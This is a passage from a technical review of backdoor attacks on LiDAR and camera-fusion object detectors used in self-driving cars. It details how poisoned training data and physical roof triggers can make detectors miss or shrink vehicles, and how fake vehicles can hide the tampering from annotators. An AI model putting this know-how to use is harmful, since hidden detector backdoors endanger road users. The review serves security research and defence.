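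The poisoned detectors seem to have learned a rule closer to "a large object on the roof" than to a specific shape. A detector poisoned with a cube missed 68% of vehicles carrying the cube but 91% of those carrying a sphere, which was twice as wide and so returned more points. Similarly, a detector trained with the 0.3-metre sphere missed 85% of vehicles carrying that sphere and 94% of those carrying a larger one. This is convenient for an attacker, but ordinary roof luggage might also activate the backdoor by accident.

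### Tests on a real vehicle, and a defence

Zhang and colleagues then drove a car with a 64-beam LiDAR towards a sedan, from 30 metres away to 5, with a real object on the sedan's roof. The backdoored detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames when the object was a large cargo bag and in 97% of 130 frames when it was a ball. Without the trigger, recall was 6% lower than that of a clean detector in the bag experiment. The attack also survived changes to the scene:

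| Change to the physical test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bag shifted by 0.1 m | 92% |
| Cardboard box in place of the bag | 76% |
| Suitcase in place of the bag | 76% |
| Target vehicle moving | 95% |
| Another car passing, with the ball as trigger | 92% |

In the last case the detector still found the passing car, which suggests that the backdoor affected only the vehicle with the trigger.

The 97% for the ball is higher than the 92% for a sphere of the same size in the digital test, probably because the digital test included every vehicle in the KITTI frames, near or far. All of the physical evidence comes from one target vehicle at short range, and consecutive frames from one drive are very similar, so the 187 frames amount to far fewer than 187 independent trials. In a later physical comparison by Chaturvedi and colleagues, which used a different trigger, this attack and BadLiDet both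 shrank boxes by less than half.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues added training frames in which vehicles carried other roof objects and kept their boxes, so that a roof object would no longer predict a missing box. They added as many of these frames as there were poisoned ones. With a random mix of spheres, cylinders and cuboids, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%. With only cuboids, in three random sizes, it fell to 72%, even though this defence assumes the defender has guessed the general shape of the bag used as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not report what happens when the correctly labelled frames greatly outnumber the poisoned ones, though a company that generates such frames by computer could easily add that many.

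### Hiding the deletion

A vehicle without a box is easy to spot in a training scan, as Zhang and colleagues admit. In a second version of the attack, they leave every real vehicle and its box alone and add fake vehicles instead. A fake vehicle is a cluster of points that looks unlike a car to a person but produces similar features in the surrogate. To make one, they start from a real vehicle's points $v$ and move them to minimise

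$$\big\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_f) \big\rVert_2 - \lambda\, d(v, v_f)$$

where $v_f$ is the fake vehicle and $x_f$ is the scan with $v_f$ in place of $v$. The function $d$ divides both clusters into small cells, marks each cell as occupied or empty, and measures how much the two patterns differ. The weight $\lambda$ balances similar features against different looks. They then add the trigger to the fake and insert it in a part of the scan with a similar density of points. The detector sees car-like features, a trigger and no box, and transfers the lesson to real cars.

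The fake vehicles carry the trigger only during training, and a real vehicle carries it during the attack. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) instead describes the fake vehicles themselves as the hidden triggers.

This indirect method makes the attack somewhat less successful. With one, two or three copies of a fake for each real vehicle in the poisoned frames, the detector missed 63%, 70% and 75% of triggered vehicles. To test whether people would notice the fakes, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 participants online and asked them to mark all vehicles in 50 frames containing 213 fakes. Only 13.5% of the observations identified a fake as a vehicle. This shows that the fakes do not look like cars with missing bounding boxes, but a professional annotator might still notice them as strange clusters, which the participants were not asked to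 look for.

### Smaller changes to the point cloud

*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of trigger, which Parsons and Li describe as a small perturbation of the raw point cloud that does not depend on any particular shape and works on several detector architectures. It leaves a reviewer less to notice than a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres. As in Zhang and colleagues' first version, the detector learns from the false annotation how to respond when the pattern appears.

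A trigger is harder to produce reliably on the road than in a data file. An attacker with access to the file can shift or add a few points at will, but a scanner measures whatever surfaces are there, and a few points can disappear when the distance or angle changes. In MOBA, Chaturvedi and colleagues criticise BadLiDet's trigger for producing sparse returns that are unreliable across viewing conditions. They also describe it as handcrafted, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate to optimise the trigger's position.

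Backdoor research also reached LiDAR semantic segmentation in 2023. A segmentation network assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes, so an attacker can change the labels point by point. Relabelling a car's points as road would have a similar effect to deleting its box in a detector's training data.

### A trigger that only the camera records

Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras, and Zhang and colleagues suggested this as a defence, since a camera may still detect a car that the LiDAR detector has missed. In BadFusion, however, the attacker tries to corrupt the combined system's 3D boxes by altering only the camera image.

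The attack depends on how the system combines its sensors. In late fusion, as Khan and colleagues describe it, separate camera and LiDAR detectors each produce boxes, and the software matches those that overlap. A trigger in the image cannot change the LiDAR detector's boxes in such a system, so the result depends on how the software handles a disagreement. BadFusion targets systems that merge features before any detection takes place. MVX-Net, for example, projects each LiDAR point $P_i$ onto the image, where it lands at pixel $(u_i, v_i)$, and joins the features from both sensors:

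$$z_i = \big[\,\phi_{\text{LiDAR}}(P_i),\; F(u_i, v_i)\,\big]$$

$F$ is the grid of features that an image network computes from the camera picture. Image locations where no LiDAR point lands contribute nothing directly.

This step removes most of an ordinary image trigger. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that typically only 25 to 35 of the 225 pixels in a 15-by-15 trigger coincided with a LiDAR point. The remaining pattern is also inconsistent, because the points land on different pixels in every frame. If the trigger has many colours, the detector might receive mostly red pixels in one frame and mostly blue ones in the next, so it has no stable pattern to learn. The image network reduces the problem somewhat, since each of its features also reflects neighbouring pixels.

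For each vehicle, BadFusion projects the LiDAR points onto the image, finds the window with the most points, and puts the trigger there, so that more of the trigger's pixels coincide with LiDAR points and are kept. The trigger has a single colour, so it matters little which ones are kept. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave a few pixels other colours, the attack's success rate on MVX-Net fell from 95.3% to 79.5%, which supports their explanation.

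The attacker has LiDAR scans for the training frames, but usually not for the scene where the attack will take place. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore trained a separate image detector, based on Faster R-CNN, to predict the densest window from the camera picture alone, using windows found with real LiDAR data as training annotations. This prediction is plausible because the density of LiDAR points on a car depends on the car's shape, distance and angle, which the picture partly shows. Using predicted instead of actual windows lowered the attack's success rate by only one to two percentage points.

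BadFusion was compared with three attacks designed for images: BadDet, UntarOD (which makes objects disappear from 2D detections), and a general attack with an optimised trigger. All used a 15-by-15-pixel trigger in 15% of KITTI training frames, and the goal was to shrink the boxes around cars.

| Attack | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger | 49.5% | 5.5% | 95.5% |
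| BadDet | 39.3% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| UntarOD | 46.7% | 7.9% | 92.0% |
| BadFusion, window predicted from the image | 95.3% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| BadFusion, window known from LiDAR | 96.7% | 91.7% | 94.3% |

The definition of success, "the ratio of bounding box sizes decreased", could mean the share of boxes that shrank or the amount by which they shrank. Chaturvedi and colleagues reduced the boxes in the poisoned annotations by 75%. If they shortened each side by that much, a perfectly learned backdoor would reduce the volume by 98.4%, so the figures in the table could be average losses of volume.

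The image attacks reached rates of 39% to 49% on MVX-Net because the detectors had learned to draw small boxes whether or not the trigger was there. The detectors' mean average precision on clean data fell from 93.8% to between 18.9% and 65.0%, low enough that users would have rejected them. BadFusion kept this precision at 88.7%. On Focals Conv-F, the image attacks had almost no effect on either measure.

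EPNet is the exception, because two of the image attacks worked about as well on it as BadFusion did. EPNet computes each LiDAR point's image feature by interpolating between neighbouring locations, so parts of the trigger that no LiDAR point hits can still affect the result. The protection that Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute to fusion therefore comes only from certain fusion methods, and a designer could remove it without noticing.

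The attack's success depends on how the training data is poisoned. Enlarging the trigger to 20 by 20 pixels in training reduced success on MVX-Net to 62.4%, which Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute to wider variation in how many of the trigger's pixels survive. Poisoning different frames, with a different distribution of surviving pixels, reduced success to 60.6% in the worst case. Once the detector had learned the backdoor, however, trigger size had little effect, and sizes from 10 by 10 to 50 by 40 pixels all gave at least 90% success.

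Three general defences barely affected the attack. Its success rate was 94.9% with random noise in the images, 95.0% with JPEG compression, and 93.1% after strong regularization followed by fine-tuning. Noise and compression mostly damage fine detail, which a single-colour patch doesn't have.

All of these tests used a trigger pasted into stored images and covered only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect. Unlike a sticker on a real car, the pasted patch did not look smaller with distance or change colour with the light.

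### Can an attacker really edit the annotations?

The attacks in this section, except the fake-vehicle version, need false boxes in the training set. Parsons and Li call this implausible because they expect reviewers to catch the boxes.

The amount of tampering supports their objection. At the rates that gave the best results, more than 500 frames have false annotations, often for several vehicles each. Simple checks would find many of them. A car box a quarter of the normal length is too short for any real car, and one moved to twice its true distance will often be on empty road. Deleted boxes are harder to distinguish from mistakes, since annotators sometimes overlook objects in crowded scenes. But a detector trained on other data could flag every confident detection that has no labelled box, and a reviewer who saw similar roof objects on hundreds of the flagged cars would probably become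 suspicious.

However, review only helps against tampering that has already happened. Zhang and colleagues mention employees of an outside training service, who receive the data after the customer has checked it. In MOBA's scenario, the attacker modifies an existing public dataset and releases the altered copy. A user who trusts the dataset's reputation may not check its boxes again, although comparing the files with the original would expose the change. The assumption that an attacker can tamper with the labels is much less plausible for a company that labels and trains in-house than for a small team that downloads a dataset from an unofficial source.

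The fake-vehicle version is also hard to classify as a dirty-label or clean-label attack. Every real vehicle keeps its correct box, and the cluster of artificial points correctly has none, so a reviewer who checks the boxes will find no mistake. The attacker still needs to be able to insert those points into the scans. Clean-label attacks also avoid false boxes, so checking annotations alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

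## Which triggers still work with a real laser scanner?

Most of the attacks described so far insert the trigger digitally into stored scans. On the road, a real object has to produce points that the detector treats as the same trigger, and the attacker does not control the scanner, its distance or its viewing angle. Parsons and Li tested their trigger only with simulated points and list a trial with a live sensor as the most immediate extension of their work. The trigger can fail in such a trial if the scanner returns fewer trigger points than the poisoned training scans contained, or if the points have a different intensity.

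### Distance and the number of points

A spinning scanner fires its beams at nearly fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. A flat patch of width $w$ and height $h$ that faces the scanner from distance $d$ receives on average

$$N \approx \frac{w}{d\,\Delta_h}\cdot\frac{h}{d\,\Delta_v}$$

points, where $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_v$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring beams, in radians. Suppose these are 0.2° and 0.4°. That is close to the Velodyne HDL-64, the type of scanner that recorded KITTI, for which *AdaSplats* (2022), a method for simulating LiDAR, gives 0.16° and 0.419°.

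At 10 metres, the beams are 3.5 cm apart horizontally and 7 cm vertically, so a patch 0.3 m wide and 0.2 m high gets about 25 points. At 20 metres it gets about six, and at 40 metres an average of one or two. The rows of beams are 28 cm apart at 40 metres, more than the height of the patch, so over a quarter of the scans miss it and the others return two or three points.

Large triggers are much less affected. With the same spacing, a ball with a 0.4-metre radius, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would still return more than 20 points at 30 metres, the greatest distance in their road test.

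### Material, angle and intensity

The intensity of a point depends on how much of the pulse's light comes back to the sensor. For a matt surface, *InvRGB+L* (2025), a method for reconstructing scenes from camera and LiDAR data, gives the usual approximation

$$I \propto \frac{\rho\cos\theta}{d^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance of the surface and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface. Tilting the surface by 60° halves the intensity, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter.

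The intensity value in the data file is a processed version of this quantity. Schwab and Kolbe (2026) note in *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* that manufacturers rescale intensity with undisclosed functions. They tested a Velodyne VLP-16, whose maker describes its readings as independent of distance, on four matt strips that reflect between 4.3% and 90% of the light. Readings were higher for brighter strips and fell with the cosine of the angle. However, they were moderately consistent only up to 15 metres. VoxelNet and PointPillars take intensity as an input as well as coordinates, so they can learn a trigger with an intensity that no real object reproduces.

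The approximation above assumes diffuse reflection, where a surface scatters light in many directions, so some always returns to the sensor. A polished surface reflects specularly, like a mirror, and sends most of the light away from the sensor unless the beam hits it almost head-on. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) reports that the intensity returned from glass peaks when the beam is perpendicular, drops rapidly as the beam tilts, and eventually becomes too weak to detect. Car bodies combine both kinds of reflection, so *InvRGB+L* adds a specular term to the diffuse formula.

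Small triggers have a further problem because a laser beam has width. Near the edge of a patch, the spot of light can fall partly on the patch and partly on the car behind it, so the reading mixes the two. If a patch returns only a handful of points, most of them may be near its edge. In the controlled tests of *Sub-Footprint Effect Correction in FW-LiDAR Point Clouds via Intra-Footprint Target Unmixing* (2026), correcting for effects within the beam's spot improved the accuracy of the intensities by 27% to 95%, compared with 1% to 71% for correcting the angle.

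### A reflectance model that reduces to a constant

In MOBA, a "material-oriented backdoor attack" presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues try to build these effects into the simulated trigger. They start with the material, scoring each candidate as 0.2 times its specular reflectance plus 0.8 times its diffuse reflectance, averaged over angles from 0° to 80°. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, scored 0.26, aluminium 0.21, copper 0.20 and paper 0.17. This ranking depends on the weights, since both metals would outrank the pigment if specular reflectance were weighted 0.3 instead of 0.2.

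To give the simulated points an intensity, Chaturvedi and colleagues use the Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of rough, matt surfaces from 1994. It treats such a surface as a collection of tiny V-shaped grooves whose walls are each perfectly matt. Its reflectance is

$$R = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A + B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big)$$

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sigma^2+0.33)}, \qquad B = \frac{0.45\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.09}$$

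The roughness $\sigma$ describes how steep the groove walls are. Light arrives at an angle $\theta_i$ to the perpendicular and leaves at $\theta_r$; $\alpha$ is the larger of these angles and $\beta$ the smaller. $\Delta\phi$ is the angle between the two directions, measured around the perpendicular. When $\sigma = 0$, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, so the surface is perfectly matt and $R = \rho/\pi$.

An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't know the angle from which a victim's scanner will see the trigger, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replace the angular terms with averages. If every value of $\Delta\phi$ is equally likely, the average of $\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)$ is $1/\pi$. For the other term, they set $\theta_i = \theta_r = \theta$, which turns $\sin\alpha\tan\beta$ into $\sin^2\theta/\cos\theta$, and average over the hemisphere with weight $\cos\theta\sin\theta$. The cosine in the weight cancels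 the one in the denominator, leaving the integral of $\sin^3\theta$ from 0° to 90°, which is 2/3. Dividing this by the integral of the weight, 1/2, gives an average of 4/3.

Multiplying the two averages gives

$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

This formula no longer depends on angle or distance, so every trigger point in every poisoned frame gets the same intensity. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $A$ is about 0.89 and $B$ about 0.23, so the bracket is about 0.99 and the result is nearly the $\rho/\pi$ of a perfectly matt surface. With the roughness of about 0.7 that Chaturvedi and colleagues list for the pigment, the bracket is 0.86, and the pigment's listed reflectance of 0.95 then gives an intensity of about 0.26.

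The derivation does not quite fit a laser scanner. Schwab and Kolbe point out that a LiDAR typically sends and receives light along the same line, so $\Delta\phi$ is always close to 0 and averaging over all its values makes no sense. The brightness that a sensor records also includes a factor of $\cos\theta$. *A unified approach to the well-posedness of some non-Lambertian models* (2016), a mathematical study of reflectance models, has this factor in its version of the formula, but MOBA's version leaves it out. With both corrections, the intensity is proportional to

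$$\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A\cos\theta + B\sin^2\theta\right)$$

For $\sigma = 0.7$, the bracketed term is 0.70 when the scanner faces the surface and 0.64 at a tilt of 60°, where a perfectly matt surface would be half as bright as when faced directly. A constant is therefore a decent approximation for a very rough surface, although MOBA's constant is at least a fifth too high. For $\sigma = 0.3$, the term falls from 0.89 to 0.62 over the same range of tilts, so a constant fits less well.

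### How many points the simulated trigger gets

MOBA's second component, the distance scaling, keeps the size of the simulated patch fixed and lets the number of points in it fall with distance. The patch is a grid of $n_y$ by $n_z$ points with

$$n_y = \max\left(m_l, \frac{s\,w}{d}\right), \qquad n_z = \max\left(m_l, \frac{s\,h}{d}\right)$$

where $s$ represents the scanner's angular resolution and $m_l$ is a minimum. Away from the minimum, the total falls with the square of the distance, as it should. But the formula has a single $s$ for both directions, while the HDL-64's beams are more than twice as far apart vertically as horizontally. In the example above, a value of $s$ that gives the right total of 25 points at 10 metres arranges them in about six columns and four rows. A real scan would have nearly nine columns and three rows.

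The minimum number of points causes a bigger error at long range. If the minimum were three in each direction, for instance, the simulated trigger would have nine points at 40 metres and beyond, whereas a real scanner would return one or two at 40 metres. The detector would then learn from distant triggers that are much easier to see than real ones.

### The road test

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained detectors on KITTI after adding the simulated trigger to vehicles in 15% of the frames and shrinking those vehicles' bounding boxes. They then recorded about 500 pairs of LiDAR scans and camera images in which a vehicle carried a real panel coated with the pigment. They made these recordings with an Ouster scanner, which is not the scanner used for KITTI. They looked up optical properties at 905 nanometres, which they state is the wavelength Ouster uses, but Ouster's data sheet for its OS1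 scanner gives 865. The optical properties of a white pigment probably differ little between the two wavelengths.

The table shows attack success rates for shrinking the box. BadFusion appears only in the row for the fusion model MVX-Net, and the other two earlier attacks appear only in the rows for LiDAR detectors.

| Detector | BadLiDet | Zhang and colleagues | BadFusion | MOBA | MOBA without reflectance model | MOBA without distance scaling |
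|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 49.7% | 43.3% | – | 93.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| SECOND | 40.2% | 34.3% | – | 94.0% | 57.1% | 79.6% |
| PointPillars | 46.2% | 39.5% | – | 90.2% | 53.1% | 85.7% |
| MVX-Net | – | – | 63.3% | 95.9% | 81.6% | 79.6% |

On clean frames, the LiDAR detectors kept a mean average precision of about 90%. On triggered frames, MOBA reduced it to 1–9%, while the two earlier LiDAR attacks left it at 71–87%. MOBA's lead is even larger by this measure than by success rate.

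The success rate rose with the share of poisoned frames. On VoxelNet, it was 70% with 5% of frames poisoned and 90% with 10%. On MVX-Net, it was 65% with 5%, 69% with 10% and 95.9% with 15%. As with the roof objects of Zhang and colleagues, this increase indicates that much of the effect comes from the backdoor and not from the panel itself.

MVX-Net resisted box removal better than the attacker's other goal. When the poisoned annotations omitted the box, 58.3% of the boxes vanished, compared with 95.3% on VoxelNet. The camera images contained no digital trigger during training, so the picture of an ordinary car may have helped MVX-Net keep reporting an object. Mean average precision on these frames still fell by 99.8%, so the boxes it did report were mostly useless.

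Success rates were similar from the left (91.7%), from straight behind (88.9%) and from the right (96.4%). At close, medium and far range, the full attack succeeded 100%, 80% and 100% of the time. The rates were 69%, 30% and 69% without the distance scaling, and 89%, 50% and 89% without the reflectance model. The table may contain an error, because the close and far rates are identical in all three versions even though a distant patch returns far fewer points than a near one. The distance results are therefore weak evidence that the trigger works when only a few beams hit it.

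### What the success rate measures

Chaturvedi and colleagues measure success in these tests by how much the boxes shrink, so the meaning of a 94% rate depends on whether "size" is volume or length. A 4.5-metre car that loses 94% of its size would appear about 1.8 metres long if size is volume, and 27 centimetres long if it is length.

These percentages look more like counts than averages of continuous measurements. All the results for shrinking boxes on MVX-Net, including those in the next table, match whole numbers out of 49, which averages would be unlikely to do. MOBA's 95.91% is 47 out of 49, and BadFusion's 63.26% is 31 out of 49. If these are counts, the test set had 49 items, about a tenth of the recorded frames, and the uncertainty range for MOBA's result is roughly 86% to 99%. Similar frames from the same drive would widen this range.

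### Does the physical model explain the success?

The paper's main claim is that realistic intensities carry the attack from the computer to the road. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this on MVX-Net by changing only the intensity of the simulated trigger points:

| Intensity of the trigger points in training | Attack success on real recordings |
|---|---|
| Oren–Nayar formula | 95.9% |
| Random values | 91.8% |
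| None | 81.6% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79.6% |

Random values did almost as well as the physical model, so an attacker might achieve most of MOBA's success without modelling the optics. If the percentages are counts out of 49, the difference is two items, well within chance. A likely reason is that training with random intensities makes the detector recognise the trigger by its shape and density, so the intensity a real scanner measures doesn't matter. Training with a fixed value of 0.5 ties the trigger to an intensity that the real panel may not produce. The Oren–Nayar formula also yields a constant, so the first and last rows compare two constants, about 0.26 and 0.5 if the researchers used the formula's output directly.

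This conclusion may not hold for every detector. According to the text, removing either component of MOBA lowers success by "approximately 10–15%", but removing the reflectance model lowered it by 37 percentage points on both SECOND and PointPillars. Intensity evidently matters more for these two detectors, so the comparison with random values would be most informative on them, but the published comparison covers only MVX-Net.

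The tests with other materials do not fit the model well either. Real copper and aluminium panels had success rates of 78.4% and 37.3%, while paper versions that looked similar had 46% to 51%. With the optical properties listed in the study, the formula gives an intensity of 0.26 for the pigment, about 0.20 for paper and only about 0.02 for copper, so copper should have done much worse than paper. Strong specular returns from a head-on view could explain copper's result, but aluminium has almost the same specular reflectance and had the lowest success rate. The panels or the recordings probably differed in some way other than diffuse reflectance.

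### The comparison with earlier attacks

Chaturvedi and colleagues reimplemented the three earlier attacks and, to make the comparison fair, gave them all MOBA's flat, rectangular trigger. This removed what the earlier designs relied on. Zhang and colleagues had used bulky objects on the roof and warned that their attack does not reach high success rates with a very small trigger. They also aimed to hide the vehicle, whereas this test measured how much its box shrank. BadFusion originally altered only the camera image, but this test also added trigger points to the LiDAR scan. The figures of 34% to 63% are for these adapted versions.

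The text also misreports the averages over the LiDAR detectors as 49.72% for the attack by Zhang and colleagues and 43.28% for BadLiDet. Those are the VoxelNet results alone, with the names swapped. The correct averages are 39.0% for Zhang and colleagues and 45.4% for BadLiDet. The abstract's claim that MOBA beats earlier attacks by "over 41%" seems to rest on the same VoxelNet figures, and the correct averages would raise the lead to about 44 percentage points.

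A more serious objection is that Zhang and colleagues hid a car in 96% to 97% of frames in their own road test without modelling reflectance. This counts against MOBA's conclusion that conventional digital triggers "fail to reliably transfer to the physical domain" because they neglect material properties. Like MOBA, they trained on KITTI and tested with an Ouster scanner. Simulating only the positions of the points was enough because their objects were large and their detector, PIXOR, received a grid that recorded whether each cell contained any points. The material therefore hardly mattered as long as the beams came back. MOBA made a small, flat trigger work on detectors that also use intensity, which is a narrower advance than the paper suggests.

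## Can a LiDAR detector be backdoored without changing any label?

The attacks that hid or shrank a car all gave the detector false information. Some deleted or altered the car's box, and the fake-vehicle version added car-like points without a box. A clean-label attacker can only add the trigger to objects that already belong to the target class, and must leave their boxes correct. An attacker who wants pedestrians reported as cars puts the trigger on some of the cars in the training data and hopes the detector learns to associate it with cars. Mirage, which Parsons and Li released in June 2026, was the first to attempt a clean-label attack on an ordinary LiDAR detector without access to the victim model.

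### Why correct labels make the attack harder

In the earlier example, the detector recognised a car with 90% probability. Deleting that car's box made the training gradient nine times as large, so the network had to learn a feature that distinguished this car from others. If the box stays, the gradient is as small as for any other car the detector already recognises. The network can predict the label from the car's shape, so learning the trigger would barely reduce the loss.

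Focal loss helps a dirty-label attacker but hinders a clean-label one, because it gives this correctly labelled car only 1/81 of the weight it would have if its box were removed from the labels.

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared backdoor attacks on image classifiers with and without changed labels. They poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When they pasted a patch on images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class, the classifier gave the target label to 88.1% of triggered test images. The rate was only 2.6% when they pasted the patch on images already in the target class and kept the labels. For a second trigger, a faint pattern blended into the whole image, the rates were 78.0% with relabelling and 1.4% without.

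An attacker can overcome this by adding the trigger to a large share of the target class. The clean-label versions of both triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time once 70% of the target class carried the trigger. By then, accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a user who compared accuracy class by class would notice the drop.

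Earlier clean-label attacks tried to make the trigger more useful to the network. The Label-Consistent attack damages the natural features of the poisoned images so that the trigger is easier to learn. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent alter target-class images so that they affect training much as triggered images from another class would. All three attacks need training data from other classes, and with 25 poisoned images none succeeded more than 6% of the time.

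### A trigger that already resembles the target class

Narcissus starts from the trigger. The older attacks picked an arbitrary pattern and tried to force an association with the target class. Zeng and colleagues look for a pattern that a classifier already associates with that class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_{(x,t)\in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ contains only images of the target class $t$, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is a surrogate model, and $\Delta$ limits how far any pixel may change. If the target class is "bird", $\delta^*$ makes pictures of birds look more like birds to the surrogate. The label of a poisoned picture then agrees with its trigger, so the victim's network can lower its loss by relying on the trigger's features.

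The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a public dataset whose classes did not overlap with the victim's, then fine-tuned it for five epochs on target-class images. With 25 poisoned images, the trigger succeeded 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it succeeded 99.9% of the time with three. The surrogate didn't have to match the victim's architecture either. The trigger succeeded at least 82% of the time for all nine pairs of architectures the researchers tried.

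A pattern that raises the probability of "bird" in an unpoisoned surrogate is also an adversarial example, so it might fool an unpoisoned victim too. This is more likely because the attacker makes the trigger three times stronger at test time than in the poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but do not say which trigger they used for that figure. If it was the Narcissus trigger, poisoning accounts for nearly all of the effect.

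### From pixels to points

Parsons and Li note that clean-label attacks on point clouds had targeted only classifiers before Mirage. The closest work on detectors was *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), which poisons camera images so that their features match those of the target class. Parsons and Li apply the Narcissus idea to LiDAR scans, with "car" as the target class and pedestrians and cyclists as the victims.

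Parsons and Li chose 3DSSD, a point-based detector, as the surrogate. They trained it on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and then fine-tuned it on cars from KITTI. The surrogate only has to tell cars from background. They argue that this teaches it more about the geometry of a car than training on several classes would, since a multi-class detector learns the boundaries between classes.

The choice of a point-based surrogate has to do with gradients. A grid-based detector assigns a point with coordinate $x$ to a cell of width $s$ by computing

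$$k = \lfloor x/s \rfloor$$

This function is flat except at the cell borders, where it jumps. If the network receives only "occupied" or "empty" for each cell, moving a point by a centimetre usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to move the point. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with PIXOR and used a smooth approximation. VoxelNet and PointPillars also pass each point's exact coordinates to the network, which provides some gradient, but that gradient doesn't reflect what would happen if the point crossed into the next cell.

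3DSSD computes its features directly from the coordinates of points and their neighbours, so a small movement changes the output gradually. Parsons and Li call it fully differentiable, which is a slight overstatement because the output can still jump when a point moves. Farthest point sampling selects a discrete set of points as the centres of neighbourhoods, and every other point is either inside or outside a given neighbourhood. Parsons and Li limit the size of each gradient to keep the optimisation stable.

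### How Mirage builds and plants its trigger

The trigger starts as 250 points scattered at random through a ball with a radius of 1 metre. The optimisation then moves the points but leaves their intensities fixed. It solves

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{den}}\big]$$

where $x$ is a KITTI scan that contains a car and all three losses depend on the surrogate's output for the scan with the trigger's points added. They consider only candidate boxes whose centres lie within 1.5 metres of the trigger, seen from above:

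- The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ raises the confidence of the candidate nearest to the trigger.
- The placement loss $L_{\text{loc}}$ pulls the centres of nearby candidates towards the trigger's centre.
- The density loss $L_{\text{den}}$ rewards having several candidates close to the trigger, so that the detection does not depend on a single one.

None of the losses refers to the size of the box, so nothing pushes the points into the shape of a car.

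Parsons and Li copy each of the 250 points four times, with shifts of about a millimetre, because detectors discard some points. They add the resulting 1,000 points to one car in each of 16 training frames, 0.5% of the total, and leave all annotations unchanged. They then take a PointPillars detector already trained normally on KITTI and fine-tune it for about 40 passes over the full training set, including the 16 poisoned frames.

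For the test, Parsons and Li put the trigger on one pedestrian in each of 100 frames and one cyclist in each of another 100. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the original object and reports a car within 3 metres of the trigger, not counting boxes that overlap a real car. If the detector misses the object but reports no such car, the result counts as a disappearance. For comparison, they poisoned a second detector in the same way with a random ball of points.

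| Detector and trigger | Pedestrians reported as cars | Cyclists reported as cars | Mean of both | Mean share that disappeared | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random ball | 29% | 55% | 42% | 58% | −7.7 points |
| PointPillars, Mirage | 63% | 83% | 73% | 26% | −6.1 points |
| SECOND, random ball | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 27.5% | −6.0 points |
| SECOND, Mirage | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 27% | −5.3 points |

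On PointPillars, the optimised trigger made the detector report a car in place of 73% of the objects, compared with 42% for the random ball. The two triggers prevented correct detection about equally often, at 99% and 100%. Pedestrians were mistaken for cars less often than cyclists were, which Parsons and Li attribute to the smaller number of laser points on a pedestrian.

Mean average precision on clean data fell from 63.6% to 57.5%, a larger loss than a stealthy attack should cause. Parsons and Li blame the extra fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original detector before fine-tuning and the random ball caused an even larger drop. The random-ball result doesn't settle the matter, since both fine-tuned detectors were trained on poisoned data. Their wider series of tests supports the explanation better, because the loss stayed between roughly 5 and 9 points while the poisoning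 rate ranged from 0.1% to 15% of frames. If poisoning were the main cause, 150 times as many poisoned frames should have made a clear difference. Whatever the cause, a user who compared the fine-tuned detector with the original would see the drop.

### Weaker transfer to SECOND

The attack on SECOND, a voxel detector, needed much more favourable conditions. Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the frames (326 instead of 16), enlarged the ball to a radius of 1.25 metres and used 1,500 points. They also relaxed the criteria for success. A car could appear up to 5 metres from the trigger, and the original object counted as missed unless a box reached an IoU of 0.6 with it, instead of 0.5. Even so, the optimised trigger produced fewer cars than the random ball (47.5% against 56.5%).

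These figures count every car box with a confidence score of at least 0.1. When Parsons and Li raised the threshold to 0.5, the success rate fell to 8.0% for the random ball and 25.5% for Mirage. The optimised trigger therefore produces fewer false cars overall but more high-confidence ones, which a driving system is more likely to act on. All published success rates for PointPillars use the 0.1 threshold. Parsons and Li say that raising it turns some misclassifications into disappearances there too, but they don't give a number, so the 73% may include many low-confidence detections.

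They attribute the weaker transfer to how the two detectors treat height. PointPillars doesn't divide its columns by height, so a dense ball of points stands out whatever its vertical structure, while SECOND's voxels can show that the ball lacks the structure of a car. This is plausible, but the two tests differ in too many settings to confirm it.

### How much of the effect is a backdoor?

The trigger could make the detector mistake a pedestrian for a car in three ways. Its 1,000 points might overwhelm the pedestrian's own points. The pattern might fool any car detector, because Parsons and Li optimised it to make an unpoisoned surrogate detect a car. Or the victim model might have learned to associate the trigger with cars from the 16 poisoned frames, and only this would be a backdoor.

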